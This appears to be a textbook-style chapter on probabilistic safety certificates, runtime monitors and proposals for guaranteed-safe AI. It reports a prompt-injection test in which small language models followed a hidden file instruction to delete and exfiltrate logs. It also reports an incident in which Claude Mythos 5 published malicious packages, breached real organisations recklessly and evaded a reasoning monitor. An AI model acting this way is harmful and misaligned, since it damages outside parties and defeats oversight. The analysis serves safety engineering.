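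The objection is right that ε is conditional on the set, and a report that gives ε without the set is misleading. But this is a poor reason to go back to a single law, because a guarantee for exactly 0.10 also rests on an ambiguity set, one whose only law is almost certainly not the true one. Widening the set makes the assumption more likely to be true, but it also leads to a higher bound or a more cautious controller.

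An engineer can also calculate how wrong the model may be before the system misses its requirement, without having to choose a radius. If the lane vehicle has to keep its failure probability below 0.01 over 100 steps, adding up the steps shows that it can tolerate Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.112 metres. The engineer still has to judge whether the wind on this road could make the pushes 12% larger than in the recordings, and weather records and experience with similar vehicles can help. The limit also assumes independent Gaussian pushes with mean 0 and steering that works as designed, so the engineer would need similar limits for a crosswind and for wear.

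## Checking in operation whether a guarantee still holds

Once the lane vehicle is in service, the engineer can check her assumptions against a new observation at every step. A *runtime monitor* is software that makes this comparison while the system operates and raises an alarm when the observations no longer fit the assumptions. The expected-decrease condition is a natural one to monitor, because a change in the wind or the steering can invalidate a certificate only by violating this condition.

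### Why one bad step proves nothing

In a system without noise, a single rise refutes a certificate that has to fall at every step. With noise, the condition limits only the average change. For the lane vehicle with B(x) = x², the expected value may rise by up to 0.01 per step. From the centre, any push of more than 0.1 metres raises B by more than that, and about one push in three is that large even when the model is exactly right. The vehicle also rarely returns to exactly the same offset, so the engineer has to combine evidence from steps that began at different offsets instead of averaging many steps from one.

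Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, do this by betting. In their example, a robot starts at a distance of 10 from its target and moves by 0.01 at each step. On flat ground it moves forwards with probability 3/4 and slips backwards with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance to the target, which must fall by at least 0.005 per step on average, and on flat ground it falls by exactly that much. Between distances 7 and 3 there may be a slope, missing from the model, that makes slips more likely. (This certificate proves that the robot arrives, but the monitor works in the same way for barrier certificates.)

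Each slip scores 3/4 and each forward step scores −1/4, so the average score on flat ground is 0. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each step it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only what it has observed so far, and afterwards

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × score)

With λ = 0.4, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.9. Five steps might go like this:

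| Step | Movement | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slip | 1.30 |
| 2 | Forward | 1.17 |
| 3 | Slip | 1.52 |
| 4 | Slip | 1.98 |
| 5 | Forward | 1.78 |

Three or more slips in five steps happen about one time in ten on flat ground, so a wealth of 1.78 is weak evidence of a slope. The bet is fair on flat ground, since 1/4 × 1.3 + 3/4 × 0.9 = 1, and no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average while the condition holds. Because the wealth also never falls below zero, Ville's inequality implies that it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, where δ is now the permitted probability of a false alarm. For δ = 0.05, the alarm sounds at a wealth of 20.

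If the slope raises the probability of a slip to 1/2, the wealth typically grows by about 8% per step and reaches 20 after about 38 steps.

The limit on false alarms covers the whole run, however long it is. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) emphasise in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that tests of this kind remain valid when the observer monitors continuously and stops at any time. A tester who instead counts clean trials has to fix the number of trials in advance.

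### Choosing the stake

The stake doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, but it largely determines how soon the monitor detects a violation. With a stake of λ = 1, detection takes about 22 steps when the probability of a slip is 1/2. On a gentler slope, where that probability is 5/16, the same stake typically shrinks the wealth by about 2% per step, even though the condition is violated. With a stake of 0.4, the wealth would reach 20 on that slope after about 310 steps.

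Betting too early also delays detection. The robot needs about 600 steps to reach the slope, and a monitor that staked 0.4 on each step would typically arrive with a wealth of 0.0003. It would then need about 140 steps with a slip probability of 1/2, instead of 38. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore keep part of the wealth in reserve and use it to open new accounts at regular intervals. Their monitors also bet nothing when the weighted average of past scores is zero or less.

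They compare three ways of weighting those scores. A *uniform* monitor weights all the scores in its memory equally, a *temporal* one gives more weight to recent scores, and a *spatial* one gives more weight to scores from states close to the current one.

### Detection rates and delays

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the monitors on artificial processes, three control systems, and 16 pairs of learned controllers and certificates. They ran each setting 50 times with δ = 0.05. The table shows how many runs ended in an alarm for six settings from the control systems. It also gives the median delay, in observations, in brackets for settings where at least half the runs ended in an alarm.

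| Change to the system | Observations with a violation | Uniform | Temporal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% feedback loss | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
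| Linear controller, 20% feedback loss | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the condition failed at some temperatures but held on average over the whole run. The average score was negative, which gave the uniform and temporal monitors little basis for betting. The spatial monitor could limit its bets to temperatures where earlier scores had been positive.

The linear controller with a 5% feedback loss violated the condition at every observation, but each monitor detected the violation in fewer than half the runs. The average score was only about 0.01, too small to distinguish reliably from noise in runs of at most 32,768 observations.

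Across all the disturbed control settings, the spatial monitor raised an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for the uniform monitor and 28% for the temporal one. But when a violation in an artificial process was only temporary, just one monitor with a single weighting scale caught it in more than half the runs, and that monitor was temporal. Dividing the wealth between several scales is a reasonable hedge, and it was often only slightly slower than using the best single scale.

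These tests also gave the monitors accurate information. In another building setting, the controller underestimated the temperature by up to 3 degrees while the monitor received the true value. A monitor using the controller's faulty thermometer might have missed the problem.

### What δ promises about alarms

The guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm, which is one that sounds even though the condition has held at every step so far. Most alarms can still be false, just as most certificates can be false under a procedure with 95% sampling confidence. If only 10 of 1,000 vehicles have invalid certificates, δ = 0.05 allows about 50 false alarms among the other 990.

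Actual false-alarm rates can be well below the limit. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar betting monitor on a system with a valid certificate, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. With a limit of 5%, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%.

A monitor that restarts on every trip gets a new 5% false-alarm allowance each time, so it can average up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 trips. To keep the chance of *any* false alarm over those trips below 5%, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the allowance among them. Each trip then has a δ of 0.00005 and an alarm threshold of 20,000, which takes about 3.3 times as long to reach at the same growth rate.

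### Why silence proves so little

There is no matching limit on missed alarms, and none is possible without further assumptions. A violation may be too small to detect, it may affect only states that the system has not visited, or it may begin tomorrow. Giacobbe and colleagues do prove a conditional result. Suppose that the expected score is at least ε at every step (this ε is unrelated to the certified bound), that no score exceeds 1, and that an account with wealth ρ always stakes ε/2. The alarm then sounds within N steps with probability at least 1 − γ if

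N ≥ (8/ε²) × ln(1/(δργ))

With ρ = 1 and δ = γ = 0.05, detecting an expected score of 0.1 requires about 4,800 steps, and detecting one of 0.01 requires about 480,000. After 4,800 steps without an alarm, an engineer therefore has good evidence against a violation of 0.1 that lasted throughout, but hardly any against one of 0.01. Even this evidence requires an account with the right stake, which depends on the size of the violation, and she does not know that size beforehand.

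Running bounds on the mismatch between a model and the real system are more informative than the absence of an alarm. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025), which uses "alignment" to mean agreement between the two, computes lower and upper bounds on the average mismatch that hold at all times with a chosen probability. If the bounds are wide, the data don't rule out a large error. But the average mismatch can be small even when the model fails locally, as happened in the building.

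### Monitoring the model itself

A monitor can also test the transition law directly. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) point out that testing a single law estimated from data is uninformative, because the estimate is almost certainly wrong. They instead test an ambiguity set of laws, using only bets that are fair under every law in the set.

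In their example, an agent on a line tries to move one cell to the right, and the set allows a success probability from 0.65 to 0.85. A bet could multiply the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. The expected factor is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the wealth is not expected to grow under any law in the set. If wind raises the real success probability to 0.95, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 67 steps. Monitoring partly answers the objection that an ambiguity set is just another guess, since it keeps testing whether the real law lies inside the set.

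The same wind lowers the success probability of moves to the left to 0.55. If the agent moves left and right equally often, its overall success rate is 0.75, as the central model predicts. A monitor that uses only the predicted probability of each outcome, and not its direction, can never detect this wind. In the main experiments, Kurečka and colleagues compared three monitors on about 210,000 runs in which an idealised monitor given the true law had raised an alarm. Their own monitor missed 5.0% of these runs, and the two older designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%.

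### When the alarm comes too late

If the logarithm of the wealth grows by g per step on average, the alarm comes after about ln(1/δ)/g steps. For an ideal monitor, whose bets are optimal for the real law, g is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real law and the modelled one. For the lane vehicle with noise of 0.11 instead of 0.10, this divergence is 0.0097, so even the ideal monitor needs about 310 steps, or half a minute of driving. With noise of 0.15, it needs about 14 steps.

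With the worn steering from the previous section, the ideal monitor needs about 240 steps to raise an alarm. The failure probability over the first 100 steps may be as high as 0.18, so some vehicles would leave the lane before the alarm. If the model leaves out burst tyres, the monitor has no evidence of one until the tyre bursts. Monitoring works best against changes that show up in many harmless steps before they cause harm.

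Cao and colleagues measured the problem on a simulated robot arm whose learned policy turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant sideways force, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its workspace. Without intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs were unsafe. With an alarm that stopped the arm and locked its joints, 19 were. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before enough evidence had built up to trigger the alarm.

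This result came from an alarm threshold that starts low and rises during the run. With a constant threshold, 40 runs were unsafe despite the stop. The lower threshold weakens the guarantee, raising the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%, although none of the 30 runs without a fault set off the alarm. The higher limit seems acceptable for a robot that can stop safely, but it would not be for a car on a motorway, where stopping is dangerous.

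### Acting on an alarm

An alarm is evidence that the certificate does not hold, but it does not predict an accident. In another test by Cao and colleagues, extra noise invalidated the certificate of an oscillating system. The alarm sounded in 47% of runs, yet none of them became unsafe. Similarly, the robot on a gentle slope still reaches its target, but more slowly than the certificate requires.

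After an alarm, the operator should stop relying on the old ε, although the alarm does not supply a new one. Kurečka and colleagues expect a separate safety controller or a human overseer to respond. The fastest response is a fallback, such as the arm's protective stop, but the fallback needs its own safety argument because stopping can be dangerous. Even where a fallback is safe, it can reduce task completion. The arm completed its task in 10 of the 180 faulty runs with the stop, compared with 12 without it.

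The operator can instead restrict the system to a narrower setting, such as calm weather or lower speeds, if it can keep operating safely there. This restores a guarantee only if a valid certificate covers that setting. An engineer can prepare by certifying a second, looser bound that holds in stronger wind, and monitoring both certificates from the start. If each monitor has a δ of 0.025, the chance of any false alarm while both certificates are valid is still at most 0.05.

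Returning to full operation requires re-certification, which means fitting a new model or ambiguity set and proving a new bound. Cao and colleagues corrected the arm's commands using data from additional faulty runs. With the correction, only one of the 180 test runs was unsafe, and 101 completed the task. The correction greatly improved performance but did not provide a new certificate. An engineer who wants one should collect a fresh sample after the repair, because recordings that end when an alarm sounds contain an unusually large share of bad steps.

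## Probabilistic guarantees for general AI systems

The lane vehicle's state is a single number, and it has one way to fail. A general AI system, such as a language model that writes code, gives medical advice and operates a computer, has no obvious unsafe set, and a short list of facts can't describe its situation. Its environment includes any software its users connect to it and people who respond to what it does. Some researchers still want the same kind of guarantee for such systems, which would be a proved limit on the probability of harm.

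### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a plan for obtaining one. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Alessandro Abate, whose work on reachability and certificates appears throughout the earlier sections. The plan has three components, which correspond to the parts of the guarantees described so far:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. This is the model M.
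- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. It fixes the unsafe set, the horizon and the tolerable probability of failure.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

The AI can remain a black box. Much like the shields described earlier, the verifier blocks any output it has not approved. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give comparable assurance. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

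Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on numbered scales.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None (0) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification | None (0) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts (7) |
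| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee (0) | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check (10) |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above. The barrier certificates for the lane vehicle are at level 9 or 10, but the world model they rely on is only one line long.

### Can anyone build the world model?

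Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can represent the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would still leave a failure rate of around 40%.

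The gap is wider for the threats that worry AI researchers most. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that the biology required for such proofs is far beyond the state of the art.

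*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Where a probability is unknown, the model can allow a range, as an ambiguity set does. The post also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players.

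The reply is right about exactness, but soundness is easy to achieve on its own. A model that allows every outcome is sound, but the only probability bound it supports is 1. The dispute is over whether a model of an open-ended setting can be sound and still give a useful bound. A reader commenting on the post calls the claim that this is possible "risible". The robot does not settle the dispute because its approximation has no certified error bound, as the post acknowledges.

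Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies. First, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets others inspect them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false. Second, they argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But an AI needs to predict the effects of only the plan it chooses, whereas a guarantee has to cover every output that the gatekeeper might approve. People may also be unable to audit the AI's own model.

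They also give a formula for how much an imperfect model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε′ at each step, a policy that always meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε′)ⁿ over n steps. This formula resembles the coupling bound for the lane vehicle. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions, an error rate of one in a thousand reduces a perfect guarantee to 37%. Keeping it at 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000.

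### Can anyone write the specification?

"Harm" is harder to specify than an offset of 1 metre or more. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dickson adds that even an authentic photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so a rule against misinformation can't only check whether each statement is true.

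The usual fallback is a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the number of user complaints. Proxies tend to fail when a system optimizes for them. For example, a system that has to keep complaints low may discourage people from complaining. Learning the specification from human choices does not solve this problem, because many sets of preferences fit the same choices, even with unlimited data.

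Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that many valuable specifications are narrow. Their examples include a machine that provably rejects logins without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is clearer than a definition of correct object recognition.

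These answers work best for the narrow examples. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list needs no model of the human body. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an agent that would bound the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence, and Dickson's objection does apply to that task. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* raises a similar problem for AI systems that might manipulate people, asking how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, or build a sound model of that psychology.

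### Can anyone do the proof?

Dickson reads the proposal as promising that complex systems in the physical world will have a failure rate of 0%, which no engineered system has. Martinez Suñe replied in a comment that the proposal requires only a quantifiable limit on the probability of harm. The proposal supports Martinez Suñe's reading, since it accepts a sound bound on the failure probability or, where no proof is available, an estimate that converges to a correct bound as computation grows. Such an estimate is a much weaker guarantee than a bound of ε, because nobody may know how far it still is from the correct bound.

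Labour is another obstacle, because proving even simple properties of software has traditionally taken specialists a great deal of time. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of this work. The AI need not be trustworthy, because a checker of a few hundred lines of code can confirm its proofs. They suggest training such a system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the outside world.

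Critics also doubt that guarantees could cover more than short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers with a design from control engineering. An advanced controller runs the system, and the verifier checks only that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety over the next couple of steps. If the check fails, the backup takes over. This turns a long proof into many short ones, but it requires a backup that can reach safety from every state the advanced controller may enter. For a software agent, stopping is often a safe backup, but it may not be if the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records between two databases.

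A more capable AI might also hide harmful effects in an output that passes the check. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only the effects that the world model represents. Stronger proof methods can't remove this risk, because it depends on the world model and the specification.

### The research programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the plan through a programme that Dalrymple launched. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

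The programme has since changed direction and abandoned a competition to choose a team that would develop specialised AI for the workflow. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. He later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

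In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million meant for specialised AI has gone to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where there is a strong precedent. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Energy grids, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools improve. The plan still includes probabilistic specifications and supermartingale certificates.

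The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its revised plan focuses on proving properties of AI outputs, especially software, for which the world model and specification are easiest to write. It reports no gatekeeper for a general AI system acting in the open world.

### A bound from cautious theories

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be a probability distribution over many candidate models. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what a verifier could then prove. It calls each candidate a *theory*. The system gives each theory a *prior* weight before seeing any data, then updates it to a *posterior* weight as observations arrive. Each theory also predicts the probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

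Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder of old files. Three theories about the files started with equal weight, and the evidence since then favours the theory that they are copies.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| All the files are copies | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| A few are originals | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Most are originals | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The weighted average is 0.0087, but if the last theory is true, the real probability of harm is almost 70 times higher. Using the most pessimistic theory of all would be safe, but with enough theories, one nearly always predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory among those that still fit the data well enough.

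To decide which theories qualify, they rank them by posterior weight and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A theory stays in the set S_α if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. Their main proposition for data that need not be independent is that if α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | data, action, true theory) ≤ max over theories i in S_α of P(harm | data, action, theory i)

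at every time and for every action. In words, the true probability of harm is no higher than the worst prediction among the theories that remain plausible. The agent acts only if that worst prediction is below a chosen threshold.

The proof uses Ville's inequality again. If the true theory generates the data, the likelihood of any other theory relative to it behaves like a gambler's wealth in bets that are at best fair. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight is therefore a supermartingale, and the inequality implies that the probability of this reciprocal ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps more than δ times its prior weight. Since α is smaller than this bound, the true theory then stays in the set, and the maximum is at least as large as the true theory's prediction.

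In the example, each theory has a prior weight of 1/3. For δ = 0.05, α can be just under 0.0167, which excludes the last theory and gives a bound of 0.02. For δ = 0.02, α has to be below 0.0067, so the last theory remains and the bound rises to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.05, the agent may delete the folder in the first case but not in the second, so a small change in the required confidence can reverse the decision.

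Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are present or absent, and its average payout depends on which of them match a hidden pattern. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, so the arms that earn most are also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 possible patterns with equal prior weight, so a δ of 0.05 requires an α below 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, very small values of α prevented nearly all explosions, but the rule rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. For values in between, the rule did about as well as averaging over the theories.

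Even a rule based on the true pattern allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 0.1. If every action carries that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 93%. The proposition bounds the harm from one action at a time, so a limit of 0.05 over a whole episode would need a threshold of about 0.002 per action.

### What the Bayesian bound assumes

The proposition requires a countable set of theories that includes the true one, which must have a prior weight above zero. Every theory must also treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and assign it a probability. This raises the same problem as the safety specification. Bengio and colleagues hope a system could learn to interpret a rule in ordinary language as such an event and spread its uncertainty about the meaning over several theories, but they leave this to future work.

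As long as records of harm are accurate, no data can distinguish a theory that predicts when harm occurs from one that predicts when someone *records* harm. An agent that followed the second theory might tamper with the records. If α is small enough, however, both theories stay in the set, and the rule can block the first attempt at tampering if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harm.

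The calculation must also be feasible. A computer can update the slot machine's 1,024 weights exactly. For the world at large, Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the weights and find the cautious theories. The theorem does not cover these networks' errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

The essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* mainly criticizes the requirement that the set of theories contain a true one. To know that it does, a developer would have to verify that the system can model the world correctly wherever harm might arise. The essay argues that in an open-ended setting, this is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. It adds that the guarantee provides no assurance if the set contains no true theory.

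The criticism has less force in a closed setting. The designer of the slot machine knows that the hidden pattern is one of 1,024, just as an engineer may know the range of a drone's mass. In the open world, the criticism seems right. Bengio and colleagues note that for independent data, if the true theory is missing, the weights concentrate on the theories closest to it. But a theory can predict ordinary observations almost perfectly and still be wrong about a rare disaster. A set without the true theory can still give a valid bound if some theory in it overestimates the harm, but the proof doesn't ensure that such a theory keeps enough weight. The essay doesn't treat the gap as a refutation, and credits the paper with showing what a rigorous bound would look like.

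### Certificates for agents that use tools

A narrower approach models only the software that an agent can act on, rather than the world. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) study language models that act by calling tools, for example to read, write or delete files. Baheri and Wei treat the language model as an unknown controller and place a shield between it and the tools.

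Such an agent's full state is its transcript, which can grow without limit. Baheri and Wei replace it with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses. In their main test, the state records whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it has permission to write, whether it has obtained confirmation, and whether it has already issued a destructive command. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands control to a person. In each state, the shield permits some actions and blocks the rest.

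To estimate the transition law, they count what followed each action in each state in the logs of earlier runs. The agent that produced the logs chose its actions in response to earlier results, so the number of observations is itself random and may depend on the outcomes. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n for each pair of state and action before looking at the data, and use exactly the first n outcomes. An engineer also lists the k states that could possibly follow. With R such pairs in all, the true probabilities differ from the observed frequencies, summed over the possible next states, by at most

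√( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2)R/δ ) )

for every pair at once, with sampling confidence 1 − δ. Suppose a call misfires in 12% of 4,000 logged cases, with two possible outcomes, 100 pairs and δ = 0.05. The formula gives 0.064, and half of that can move from one outcome to the other, so the true misfire rate is at most about 15%. With 400 cases, the limit would be about 22%.

If the logs contain fewer than n cases, the method allows any probabilities over the listed outcomes. An untried action that could lead directly to harm is therefore treated as certain to do so. The standard backward recursion then uses the worst permitted action and the worst probabilities at every step. The result bounds the failure probability for every controller that obeys the shield, so an operator can replace the language model without computing a new certificate. The shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues share this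 property but need a set number of samples for each action, whereas Baheri and Wei's method uses ordinary logs.

The first test of the method used a grid of 49 cells, for which the exact answer could be computed. An agent had 16 steps to cross the grid without entering a block of nine unsafe cells, and its moves sometimes slipped. From 12,000 logged episodes, the method certified a failure probability of at most 0.072, while the exact value for the worst permitted controller was 0.009. The shield blocked about half of all state–action pairs. Another test used 100 new data sets at each of two sample sizes and produced no false certificates. By the zero-failure formula, this supports a false-certificate rate of at most 3% for each size.

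In the file-system test, the agent had to make an authorised change in a protected directory within ten calls. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a careful scripted agent and contained no harmful sequences. One shield treated the frequencies observed in these logs as exact. It certified zero risk, but an adversarial controller running under it caused harm every time. The robust shield also certified zero risk while blocking only 4.2% of state–action pairs, and the adversarial controller never caused harm under it.

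Baheri and Wei then applied the same shield to language models. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows four of the seven controllers, each run for 150 episodes.

| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, with shield | Success, no shield | Success, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
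| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

Without the shield, the largest of these models followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes. The middle one did better with the shield because, after a blocked call, it asked for the confirmation it had skipped. None of the seven controllers caused harm in 1,050 shielded episodes, so the 95% upper confidence limit on their average rate of harm is 0.29%.

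These models are small, and a stronger one might find harmful routes that they missed. The certificate covers a stronger model too, but only for harms that the chosen facts can express. In this test, an authorised change counts as a success even if its content breaks the service. The engineer must also have listed the harmful outcome as possible in advance, although the logs need not contain any failures.

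The certificate also relies on the Markov assumption, so the chosen facts and the action must capture everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei tested this on their logs and found no violation. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a violation in four of seven cases. They stress that such a test can show that the chosen facts are insufficient but can never prove that they are sufficient.

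Their formula shows how much the bound depends on this assumption. If the transcript can shift the next-state probabilities by a total of up to η, the bound over T steps rises by at most Tη/2. The largest shift measured in the file system was 0.08, which chance alone could easily produce in this test. If that shift were real, it would raise the bound by as much as 0.4 over ten steps, when the permitted risk was 0.05. Keeping the increase to at most 0.05 requires an η of at most 0.01, and the test is far too insensitive to confirm a value that small.

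The other guarantees for language models described earlier are narrower, because neither the conformal filter for answers nor Cao and colleagues' runtime monitor bounds the probability that a sequence of actions causes harm.

### A simulation connected to the internet

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed a failure of the kind of assumption these guarantees depend on. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the internet connection open.

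In one test, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In other tests, models broke into the systems of two more organisations. Anthropic found these cases among 141,006 test runs, and in August it found a fourth from January.

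Suppose an engineer had certified beforehand that a test run would damage a real outside system with probability at most one in a million. If her model M assumed a sealed network, the proof would have been easy, and she could even have claimed a probability of zero. The theorem would still be true, but it holds only under M, and M's transition law did not include the real possibility that an upload could reach the public registry.

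If her model had included the network connection in the state, a different clause would have failed, because the guarantee would have covered only runs that started with the connection closed, and these started with it open. In Baheri and Wei's framework, the list of possible outcomes for an upload would have been incomplete, which also voids the certificate. A smaller ε would have made no difference in any of these versions. A modest ambiguity set would not have helped either, because the probability that an upload reaches the real registry changes from zero to nearly one.

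The engineer might instead have relied on the models to stop once they saw that their targets were real. Anthropic's first report came close to this view, describing the incidents as more like an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had believed a false statement about their environment. In September, after closer study, Anthropic revised that judgement and concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

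A guarantee that covers every controller would have needed no assumption about how the models would react, but it would have needed a correct description of the network. Checking every route to the internet before the tests could have provided that description. Monitoring could also have helped, depending on what the monitor observed. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch such behaviour. Another new monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

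Engineers can seal the network only when the task doesn't require network access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions there as well. A model of that environment could have described the connection correctly, but to bound the probability of harm, an engineer would also have had to specify which actions on the open internet count as unauthorised, and either block them or prove that Mythos 5 would rarely take them.

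## Confidence in the argument behind a probability

An engineer who had certified a one-in-a-million risk for the test network would have relied on a valid proof that falsely assumed the network was sealed. She could not have known beforehand that the assumption was false, but she could have estimated the probability that it was and included it in her risk estimate.

To do this she needs two numbers. The *claim probability* is the number inside the claim, here one in a million. Her *argument confidence* is her degree of belief that the reasoning and assumptions behind the claim are sound, including the assumption that the model fits the real system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares argument confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If forecasts of a sunny day have been right 19 times in 20, the 95% describes how reliable those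 forecasts have been, not tomorrow's weather.

### How the two numbers combine

Let c be the argument confidence. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(failure) = c × P(failure, if the argument is sound) + (1 − c) × P(failure, if it is not)

If the argument is sound, the failure probability is at most ε. If it is unsound, the proof gives no limit, so the failure probability could be as high as 1. Therefore

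P(failure) ≤ cε + (1 − c) ≤ ε + (1 − c)

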